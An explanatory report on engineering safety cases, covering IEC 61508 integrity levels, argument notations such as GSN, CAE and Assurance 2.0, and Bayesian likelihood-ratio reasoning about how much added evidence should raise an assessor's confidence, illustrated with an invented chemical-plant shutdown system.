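# Safety cases and whether added evidence should raise confidence in a system's safety

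## Safety cases, functional safety and the meaning of confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or operates the system writes it. An assessor (a regulator, a customer or an independent reviewer) reads it and decides whether the system may go into service. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and railway systems need a safety case for approval. Engineers call the same kind of argument about another critical property, such as security, an assurance case.

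The evidence in a safety case usually includes test results, analyses of the design and code, records of how the developers worked, and operating history. It rarely removes all doubt, so even after reading it all, an assessor still has to judge how much doubt remains and whether another document should reduce it.

The technical parts of the discussion use one invented example. A chemical plant has a vessel that can burst if its pressure gets too high. Sensors measure the pressure, a computer compares the readings with a limit, and valves cut off the feed when the readings exceed that limit. The developers claim that this automatic shutdown system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the emergencies in which it is needed.

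### Functional safety

The shutdown system belongs to functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronic and software protection working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standard in this field, explains the term in a basic guide using the example of an electric motor (IEC, 2004). A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard (anything with the potential to harm people), but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect or do anything.

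Designers of such protection need a hazard analysis to determine what the protection must do and a risk assessment to determine how reliably it must do it. In IEC's example, a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the power must cut out and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The acceptable failure rate for the interlock depends on whether a failure would cause a bruise or the loss of a hand, and on how often people lift the cover.

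For protection that acts only occasionally, engineers express reliability as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it is needed. The protection reduces the frequency of accidents by a factor of 1/pfd. In an example from IEC (2022), a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the frequency to once in 800 years, though the accident would be just as deadly. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the interval would be 10,000 years.

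The standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable protection in any industry, and committees have derived versions of it for process plants, machinery and nuclear power. Its second edition, from 2010, is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the third. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and requires more rigour from developers at each higher level.

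| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

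A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands therefore places the plant's shutdown function at SIL 3.

### Why software has no component failure rate

IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions and describes the first kind, random hardware failure, as "your kit breaks". Parts corrode, wear and crack. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but large numbers of similar valves stick at a fairly steady rate, so an engineer can look up the rates for the parts and calculate a failure rate for the assembly. Duplicating parts also helps, because two valves seldom stick on the same day unless they share a cause.

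A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Software errors cause systematic failures. Suppose a shutdown program mishandles the case in which two pressure sensors disagree while a third is under test. Every copy of the program has had that fault since it was written, and fails whenever that case arises. A spare computer running the same program receives the same readings, so it fails too. For this reason, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, allows only limited credit for simple redundancy in software. Differently designed programs should do better, but ONR still considers it an open research question whether two complex computer systems will fail on different occasions.

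Mistakes in the specification, such as a missing requirement, are also systematic, and component failure rates don't account for them. They are common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied 34 incidents involving control systems, and according to the IEC's summary, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, defend the use of a pfd for software against experts who thought reliability figures were meaningless for programs because programs fail systematically. They argue that even if a program is deterministic, the people who depend on it don't know which inputs will make it fail or when those inputs will occur. The pfd measures that uncertainty. A program therefore has a pfd only relative to a pattern of demands, and the same code could have a different pfd at another plant.

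So the number is meaningful, but engineers have to infer it from evidence about the program as a whole, because they cannot get it by adding up parts. A note to the definitions in IEC 61508 says that no one can accurately quantify systematic failure rates, yet the standard's levels are numerical ranges, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that two of its parts discuss statistical testing of software. ONR is cautious. Without a robust justification, its inspectors should credit a computer-based system with a pfd no better than about 3 in 10. With the best justification that current techniques allow, the limit for any single system is 1 in 10,000, which excludes practically the whole SIL 4 range. A developer who wants to claim a figure between those two limits has to justify it in the safety case.

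### From rules to arguments

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The general reasoning behind them owes more to a British committee on health and safety at work, chaired by Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that the law already included nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and that a new regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to final form. Yet five of every six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved no breach of a specific rule, so full compliance would not have prevented most of them.

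*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) draws two lessons from the committee's work. Prescriptive rules encouraged employers to comply without thinking, so they missed ways of reducing risk that no rule mentioned. The rules were also often out of date before they took effect or soon after. The alternative was to make operators assess their own risks, choose their own controls and show that those controls were adequate.

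That approach reached the North Sea only after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and had found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that this system of inspection paid too little attention to how the operator managed safety, and that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well. The Energy Secretary described the remedy to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Each operator would prepare a safety case covering its management of safety, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Most of the new regulations would set goals, though Cullen expected that some detailed rules would still be necessary. The resulting regulations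 took effect on 31 May 1993, as HSE records.

Other industries, including the railways, then adopted safety cases. In 1997 a British defence standard became the first to explicitly require one for software, according to the chapter *Safety and Assurance Cases*. Carmakers now use them, as do makers of some medical devices in the United States. It is hard to establish whether safety cases have made anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who work in the field, found little empirical evidence of what safety cases deliver, and almost no research comparing them with other uses of the same money and effort.

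The change certainly moved the burden of proof to the operator. An inspector enforcing prescriptive rules checks for required features such as a guard rail, whereas a safety case assessor has to decide whether the operator's argument for safety is good enough. In the nuclear industry, ONR expects the company responsible for the plant to show both that it produced the system well and that a separate team has searched the finished product for faults. The final decision is whether the plant may rely on the system. As Graydon and Holloway observe, common definitions require the argument to be "compelling", so an authority that decides on that basis must somehow judge how much confidence the argument justifies.

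### A claim and confidence in the claim

The claim about the shutdown system is that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Confidence is the assessor's probability that this claim is true, say 99%, and doubt is the remaining 1%. Reading a report can change confidence, which depends on what the assessor knows, but not the pfd, which depends on the program and the demands the plant makes on it. People often confuse the two figures because both are probabilities and both sound like measures of safety.

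According to ONR, supporting a pfd of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 46,000 realistic tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50%. By the same arithmetic, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would take some 4,600 tests at 99% and 700 at 50%. ONR's percentages are statistical confidence levels, which match an assessor's own probability only if the assessor started from suitable opinions. If a developer claims a pfd of 1 in 1,000 without stating the confidence, readers can't tell how much testing supports the claim.

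Lower confidence also raises the chance of failure that the assessor should expect on the next demand. That chance is the average of all the values the pfd might have, each weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in it. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an assessor who thinks the most likely pfd is 0.003, well inside SIL 2. The true pfd cannot be less than zero but could be many times 0.003, so doubt mostly extends the range upwards. They model this with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. When the curve is narrow, the average is 0.004. When it is wide enough that the assessor has only 67% confidence in SIL 2 or better, the average reaches 0.01, the edge of SIL 1, although the most likely value is still 0.003.

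Real assessors' opinions seem to be lopsided in this way. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a description of a safety function, answered their requests for more information, and let them discuss it. Three had serious doubts and assigned very high failure rates. The larger group were about 90% confident that the system met SIL 2, but the pfd implied by their answers was 0.01, again on the boundary with SIL 1. A study of 12 people and one system provides little evidence about assessors in general, and the experimenters conclude only that a lopsided curve is plausible.

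Often an assessor will not commit to a whole curve and will say only, "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000." Bloomfield and colleagues work out the worst that this can mean. Let *y* be the claimed bound and *x* the doubt. In the worst case the pfd equals *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails every single time if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

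(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, this comes to about 0.011, which is eleven times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. To guarantee 1 in 1,000 this way, an assessor could start from the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000, but would need 99.91% confidence in it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the bound is harsh. If the assessor could be sure that the true pfd was at most 100 times the claimed one, 99% confidence would give about 2 in 1,000. But that assurance would need its own argument, which they think would be hard to defend.

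Assessors already make a rough version of this trade. When the evidence points to SIL 2 but they are uneasy about it, they tend to treat the system as SIL 1. The computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is close to the running example. Doubts about how its software had been developed led assessors to raise its judged pfd tenfold.

Standards have been slow to specify how much confidence is enough. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield and two colleagues found that the software part of IEC 61508, as it stood in 2007, did not contain the word "confidence", while the hardware part required 70% confidence in failure data. ONR now wants 95 to 99% for most purposes. British safety regulation has long required that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that operators must keep reducing it until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. Two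 of the three researchers had served on a study group that proposed a companion principle, that operators should also be as confident as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007, but ONR comes close in its current guide, where it expects a company to justify its confidence in a system and explain why it could not reasonably do more.

It is natural to respond to such a demand by adding to the file. Suppose the assessor of the plant's shutdown system has read the whole case and is 95% confident in the claim, but the regulator wants 99%. The developers return with another report. It might record 4,000 new simulated emergencies without a failure, or a second reading of the code by the team that did the first. Or it might list forty faults that independent checkers found and the developers have since corrected. ONR would want the inspector to think less of the process that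 let those faults through. The developers will file any of these reports as supporting evidence. Should it make the assessor more confident?

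## How claims, argument and evidence are connected

A report on 4,000 new tests supports a claim about a shutdown system only if there is reason to think the tests are relevant to that claim. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues call evidence without argument unexplained and argument without evidence unfounded. To judge the value of a new report, an assessor therefore has to find the claim it supports and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers have several methods for writing down this reasoning, and the best known are based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s analysis of how arguments are structured.

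### Toulmin's model of argument

Toulmin's scheme applies to any kind of reasoning, including legal argument, science and everyday conversation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the scheme's six elements, and the tests of the plant's shutdown system can illustrate each one.

The *claim* is that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The *data* are the records of 4,600 simulated emergencies with no observed failures. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the data to the claim: a system that gets through that many realistic, independent trials very probably has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The *backing* is the justification for the warrant, in this case probability theory. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the claim might be false despite the data. For example, the simulator may never have produced the very fast pressure rises that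 happen in the real vessel. The *qualifier* gives the strength of the conclusion, such as "with 99% confidence".

Claims and data are easy to find in most safety cases, but warrants are harder because people who share one seldom state it. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, quote Toulmin's description of warrants as general ways of arguing on which people implicitly rely. Two engineers on the same project can safely leave a warrant unstated, but an outside assessor may assume a different one or fail to think of any.

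### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, partly from Toulmin's work. Hawkins describes it as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. An author draws the argument as linked shapes with the main claim at the top. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six core elements.

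| Element | Shape | Contents | Example from the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | Argument over each hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | The test log |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | The list of pressure hazards |
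| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The list includes every credible hazard |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | The regulator accepts arguments over hazards |

Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means it is undeveloped. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

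Such a diagram makes it easy to see which claim each document supports and which claims have no support yet, but it shows much less about why the support is good enough. Two solid arrows from a goal to its subgoals mean that the subgoals, if true, are sufficient to establish the goal, but strategies and justifications are optional, so the author need not explain why. Even a strategy describes only the approach. For example, "Argument over each hazard" describes how the author divided up the problem, but not whether the division covers everything. The standard also defines two strategies under one goal as both necessary, so the core notation cannot show that either would be enough alone.

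The working group gives an example of these gaps. An author claims that an industrial press is acceptably safe, and supports this directly with the claim that a safety cage surrounds its motor, clutch and drive belts. The group calls this a "leap of faith" and repairs it by adding, between the two claims, an argument over all the operating hazards and a claim that one of them, an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery, is under control. Once these steps are written down, a reader can ask about the other ways a press can injure people.

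The group also makes clear that GSN only documents an argument somebody has asserted, and that drawing the argument does not make it true. Software can check that the arrows follow the notation's rules, but it can do little to check the reasoning because, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out, the meaning of the notation remains largely informal.

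### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed the other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has three basic elements. A claim is an assertion about the system or part of it. Evidence supports the claim and can be a fact, an assumption or a subclaim with its own support. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and Bishop and colleagues equate it with Toulmin's warrant and backing combined.

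A CAE diagram has a place for the warrant at each step, whereas a GSN author can omit it. Bishop and colleagues sort arguments by type. A deterministic argument applies rules to reach a true or false answer, as a proof does. A probabilistic argument reaches a number, as reliability testing does. A qualitative argument relies on compliance with standards or on the skills and experience of staff, which are only indirectly linked to the property that matters. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic ones to qualitative ones.

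Having a place for the warrant doesn't ensure that anyone fills it in properly. Bishop and colleagues often found the link between evidence and claim tenuous in the software safety cases they had encountered. Plain CAE also leaves implicit the conditions under which a step works. Later users of the notation call these conditions side claims (sideclaims in this report), but even these users tend to leave them out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits many of its own for brevity, with the caution that a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

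### Assurance 2.0

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets out a stricter version of CAE that allows only five kinds of step, called blocks.

*Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, so "safe enough for this plant" might become "fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies". *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, for example by hazard or component. *Substitution* moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about another, as when an engineer argues from a model of the valves to the valves themselves. *Calculation* derives a claim by working out a value, such as the failure rate of an assembly from the failure rates of its parts. *Evidence incorporation* connects the lowest claims to the evidence.

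Each block generally has a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. In a decomposition by hazard, the sideclaim is that the list includes every hazard and that the author has considered them in combination as well as singly. Bloomfield and Rushby write the relationship as

sideclaim → (subclaims → claim),

where the arrow means "implies". This is logically equivalent to

(sideclaim and subclaims) → claim.

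So although a sideclaim looks like a footnote, it is a premise like any other, and the author has to support it with evidence.

The method uses deductive steps wherever possible, in which the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. In an inductive step, the subclaims only make the claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, because a step with nothing missing would be deductive. Making the author look for the missing premise exposes the doubt. If no one can identify the premise, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, suggests that a software tool could insert an unsupported sideclaim meaning "something missing here", so that the gap at least stays visible.

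One approach to safety cases uses two claims to connect evidence to the argument, because no logical rule leads from test results to a statement about the world. The lower claim states "something measured" and should stay close to the evidence itself, for example that the system passed these tests. The upper claim states "something useful", such as a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The step between them usually relies on a body of theory that specialists have developed and checked elsewhere, so the safety case only has to refer to the theory and show that it applies.

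An example from a tutorial by Holloway shows why the theory matters. A teenager, Jon, wants a lift to a game from his friend Tim, and Jon's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. All four sound sensible, but facts about Tim can't show whether they are the most important considerations or whether they are enough. That takes general knowledge of what makes young men safe or dangerous drivers, which in Toulmin's terms is the warrant and its backing.

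The method allows assessors to calculate probabilities only after they have judged the argument valid and sound. An argument is valid if each step establishes exactly the claim that the next one uses. It is sound if, in addition, every item of evidence is strong enough to meet a threshold and the justification for every step leaves no credible doubt that could change the decision. Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement. Assessors who then want a figure for confidence can calculate one, working up from the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this order because a calculation can't repair a gap in the argument. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the shutdown system copes with every hazard on the list. If nobody has argued that the list is complete, that figure applies only to the listed hazards, even if the calculation carries it up to the top claim.

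Many engineers think that requiring deductive steps is too demanding. Weaver and colleagues consider a provably valid and sound argument unobtainable for most systems, which is why GSN accepts conclusions that follow only with some probability. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the premises of a safety case are only "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is no more certain than that. Their rule that steps must be deductive moves doubt out of the steps and into the sideclaims and evidence, where an assessor can find it. But an author can lazily make any step deductive by adding a sweeping enough sideclaim, so the rule's value depends on assessors demanding evidence for sideclaims as firmly as for everything else.

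### The case for the shutdown system

The argument for the plant's shutdown system has two legs, that is, two separate lines of argument for the same claim. One relies on testing. The other relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. In outline:

- Top claim: the shutdown system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.
  - Hazards: the vessel's outlet blocks, its cooling fails, or the feed regulator sticks open.
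  - Sideclaim: the hazard list is complete, including combinations of hazards.
  - Subclaim: in emergencies that these hazards cause, the system fails fewer than 1 time in 1,000.
    - Testing leg
      - Claim: the system passed 4,600 simulated emergencies covering all three hazards.
      - Evidence: the test log.
      - Sideclaims: the oracle is correct; the simulated emergencies match real ones in kind and in frequency.
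    - Formal verification leg
      - Claim: the program meets its specification for every possible input, and the sensors, computer and valves together fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.
      - Evidence: a machine-checked proof, and failure records for the components.
      - Sideclaims: the specification is correct; the plant runs the same program that the developers verified.

The test oracle is whatever decides whether a result counts as a pass or a failure. It might be an engineer with a checklist or a second program that compares the valves' response with the expected one. If the valves must close within two seconds but the oracle accepts five, the log will record passes for shutdowns that came too late to save the vessel. Evidence from tests of AI systems depends on similar conditions. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a successful test of an emergency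 procedure for taking down a dangerous system supports the claim above it only when paired with a sideclaim that the test represents real-world conditions.

The specification matters even more, because both legs may depend on it. Suppose it omits the case where the pressure sensors disagree. The proof can still succeed, because the program meets the specification as written. If the testers wrote their oracle from the same document, the oracle has no correct answer for that case either. The layout shows the two legs as separate and doesn't show that one mistake could undermine both.

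Some sideclaims are not strictly true. For example, statistical testing usually assumes that each emergency is independent of the last, which is only approximately true of a real plant. *Understanding* (2026) calls such useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and suggests that Assurance 2.0 could develop a more explicit way of representing them.

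The assessor can use the layout to ask where each new report belongs. The 4,000 extra simulated emergencies extend the test log, but if the same oracle judged them, they are not independent evidence that the oracle is correct. The second reading of the code can't be placed until someone states which claim it supports. The list of forty corrected faults is even harder to place, because it might count in favour of the repaired program or against the process that produced the program.

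### Separating safety from confidence

The outline mixes statements about the plant, such as "the valves close when the outlet blocks", with statements about whether to trust the test log, such as "the oracle is correct". In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing these as two linked arguments, which together they call an assured safety argument.

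The safety argument covers only the chain of causes that leads to each hazard and what the system does to break it. Every goal in it must be a claim about the system or its parts. Test reports and other products of development may appear only as evidence or context. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. It connects to the safety argument at assurance claim points, which are small black squares in a GSN diagram.

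There are three kinds of claim point. The first is on the step from subgoals to a goal, where the author must explain why dealing with the listed hazards would make the system safe. The second is on the link to context, where the author of the shutdown system's safety case must show that the hazard list is the right one and free of errors. The third is on the link to evidence, where the author must show that the test log is trustworthy and appropriate for the claim. At each point, the author gives reasons for belief, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, and argues that those gaps are tolerable.

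Hawkins and colleagues apply this to an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, and one possible gap is that a word processor corrupted the file. They accept the gap because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a design that differed from the document. A large safety case has too many links to explain each in this much detail, so they advise safety case writers to begin with the steps that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a gap. An assessor who did this might discover that both legs of the shutdown case depend on one specification.

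This separation mainly prevents padding. With a single argument, they say, authors tend to include anything that passes the test "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Almost every document passes, so authors add staff CVs, tool manuals and audit reports just in case. The bulk then makes it harder to notice that a necessary part is missing. With the separation, the testers' training records have to be attached to a particular point, such as the link to the test log. They can give an assessor more reason to trust the log, but they can't count as further evidence that the valves will close.

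Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that the core argument becomes clearer and shorter, though they give no measurements. Bishop and colleagues similarly proposed one tree of claims about the system and another about the quality of the safety case. In 2025 Hawkins still described a single argument that mixes both kinds of claim as the most common form.

Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument also has a drawback. In Assurance 2.0, the claim that the hazard list is complete is a premise, and the argument fails without it. In an assured safety argument, the same claim can appear in the confidence argument instead, so someone who reads only the safety argument sees a black square marking the link and may not follow it up.

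### A complete diagram with a missing warrant

Suppose the developers of the shutdown system draw a different argument in GSN. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe. The strategy under it is "argument over the activities in the safety plan", which leads to four separate goals, that the team completed the hazard analysis, the code review, the testing and the formal verification. Each goal leads to a circle that refers to a signed record. The justification given is that the industry's standard requires these activities.

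The drawing is correct. Every goal is a proper statement, every branch ends in evidence, no arrows form a loop, and the records are genuine. But the argument is "we planned these activities and completed them, so the system is safe", and the conclusion doesn't follow. The records show that the work was done, but not what the results were. A test campaign is complete even if the system failed forty tests, and so is a hazard analysis that overlooked the blocked outlet.

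The missing warrant would be something like "Any system on which a competent team completes these activities is acceptably safe." This is a bold generalisation, and under Toulmin's model it would need backing, perhaps the operating records of many earlier systems developed in the same way. Bishop and colleagues identify the step from the quality of a development process to the reliability of the product as one of the difficult ones. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group likewise classes process evidence as indirect when the claim is about a product, and notes that people often find it unconvincing on its own.

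Some researchers nevertheless build assurance around process. In *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance*, Diskin, Annable and colleagues (2019) propose that calling a system safe amounts to modelling the safety process as engineers defined it and as they carried it out, then checking that the second model conforms to the first. This check could catch a skipped activity. But conformance is only as good as the process itself, so the warrant now lies in the definition of the process, and someone still has to defend it.

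Arguments about the product can also lack a premise they need. In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum ask when a safety argument is properly formulated, and give the example "All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe." The premise is about the system rather than the paperwork, but the argument also needs the premise that the engineers identified all the hazards that matter.

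The methods differ in how clearly they expose the gap in the developers' diagram. GSN allows the gap, since the strategy names an approach and the justification cites a standard. CAE provides a place for the warrant, but a careless author could simply write "compliance with the safety plan" there. Assurance 2.0 would require a sideclaim strong enough to make the step deductive. That sideclaim would have to say that completing the plan guarantees a safe system, and an assessor who read it would want to see the evidence. The rule of Hawkins and colleagues is the most direct. Under it, a statement that the team completed its testing belongs in the confidence argument, because it is not about the system or any part of it. There it can help to show that the test log is trustworthy. Moving all the completed activities to the confidence argument leaves the top claim of the safety argument without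 any support.

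## How much one piece of evidence can change confidence

An assessor is 95% confident that a plant's shutdown system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and the regulator wants 99% confidence. To decide whether a new report closes the gap, the assessor should ask how probable such a report would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which determines how much the report should change the assessor's confidence.

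### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let C be the claim and E the evidence, and write P(C | E) for the probability of C once the assessor knows E. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

The same rule applies to the opposite claim, "not C". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves

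P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence, the last bracket is the odds before it, and the middle bracket is the likelihood ratio. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 99/19, or about 5.2, so the report must be about five times as probable if the system meets the claim as if it doesn't.

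An assessor's final confidence also depends on their initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a medical test that detects a disease whenever it is present but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. If 1% of the population has the disease, a positive result raises the odds of having it from 1:99 to 10:99, which is still only about a 9% chance. People who try this problem give an average answer of 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they are judging how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, but a regulator needs to know how probable the claim is. The same likelihood ratio would raise the confidence of the shutdown system's assessor from 95% to 99.5%.

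Evidence that fits a claim can also count against it. The statistician I. J. Good imagined two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. One also has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Suppose our world is one of these, and a bird picked from it at random is a black raven. That is about ten times as probable in the world with the white raven, so the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. An assessor who asks only whether a report fits the claim leaves out how probable the report would be if the claim were false.

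### Evidence that would look the same either way

If the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should not change. In the earlier example, the valves must close within two seconds, but the lax oracle accepts five. A system that takes four seconds therefore gets the same clean log as one that takes one second. The log is evidence that the valves close within five seconds, but no number of tests with this oracle can distinguish a four-second system from one that meets the two-second limit.

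An activity that could not have returned bad news cannot return good news either. This follows from the fact that present confidence is an average of the confidence the assessor would have after each possible result:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E).

An assessor's confidence before a test should equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if no result could lower their confidence, none can raise it. For example, if testers rerun every failed campaign, adjusting the simulator until the system passes, and file only the last log, an assessor who knows this can predict that the log will be clean and learns nothing from reading it.

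The same equation limits how much a good result can raise confidence when a bad one was possible but unlikely. For a good result to raise confidence from 95% to 99%, the assessor must have given that result a probability of no more than 96% beforehand. If they gave it 90%, a bad result would have had to lower their confidence to 59%. Assessors can use this to check whether their opinions are consistent. If they say a good result would greatly raise their confidence but a bad one would barely lower it, their opinions are inconsistent unless they thought the bad one quite likely.

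### What a second report adds

With two items of evidence, the assessor multiplies the odds by two ratios, but has to calculate the second on the assumption that they already have the first:

P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | not C, E1).

Suppose a consultant rewrites the test log as a clearer report with charts. Given the same log, the consultant would write the same report whether or not the system meets the claim, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The report might help the assessor understand the log, but counting it as further evidence would count the same tests twice.

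Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, derive a closely related result:

P(C | E1, E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | E1).

The left side is the proportion by which the second item raises confidence. It is large when the second item would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Once a system has passed many tests, more passes are unsurprising, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same formula to safety cases for AI.

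Suppose that one percentage point of the assessor's 5% doubt is about faults that the 4,000 extra simulated emergencies could reveal, and the other four points are about faults that the oracle would wrongly pass. Under the most generous assumptions, a system that meets the claim is certain to pass the new tests, and the tests are certain to catch every fault of the kind they can reveal. An inadequate system would still pass with a probability of 4/5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and confidence rises from 95% to just under 96%. Further tests with the same oracle could not raise it any higher, but a review of the oracle could, because it would address the other four points of doubt.

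A second reading of the code by the same team has a similar weakness, since a fault that escaped them once will probably escape them again. If they would miss it again 90% of the time, a clean second reading has a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and raises the assessor's confidence from 95% to at most 95.5%. If a separate team would miss the fault only 30% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 3.3 and the assessor's confidence could reach 98.4%, even if that team's report were identical to the first team's.

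### Good's measure of the weight of evidence

Good and Alan Turing used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in their codebreaking work during the Second World War. It is now known as Good's measure:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a piece of evidence equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. Irrelevant evidence has zero weight, and contrary evidence has negative weight. The weights of successive items can be added, provided the assessor calculates each one given the items before it. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires a total weight of 0.72 in base-10 logarithms.

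One rival measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probabilities directly, as log [P(C | E) / P(C)]. It is easy to understand but works poorly when confidence is already high, as it is for most safety claims. An assessor who is already 95% confident cannot score any evidence above 0.022, even evidence that proves the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby like Keynes's measure as a first check but recommend using several measures, because the assessor has to answer a different question for each. For Good's measure, the assessor must estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, and so must think through a case that the developers have no reason to put forward.

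Few assessors can estimate such probabilities with any precision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from words, with "very confident" standing for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5, "surprised" for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01. An assessor who would be confident of getting a clean log from an adequate shutdown system, and surprised to get one from an inadequate system, has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise their confidence from 95% to 99.4%. If they would be only neutral about a clean log from an inadequate system, the ratio drops to 1.8 and their confidence rises only to 97.2%. These numbers are crude, but they show that the judgement that matters most is how likely an inadequate system is to produce a clean log. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using any numerical score as a rigid test of acceptance.

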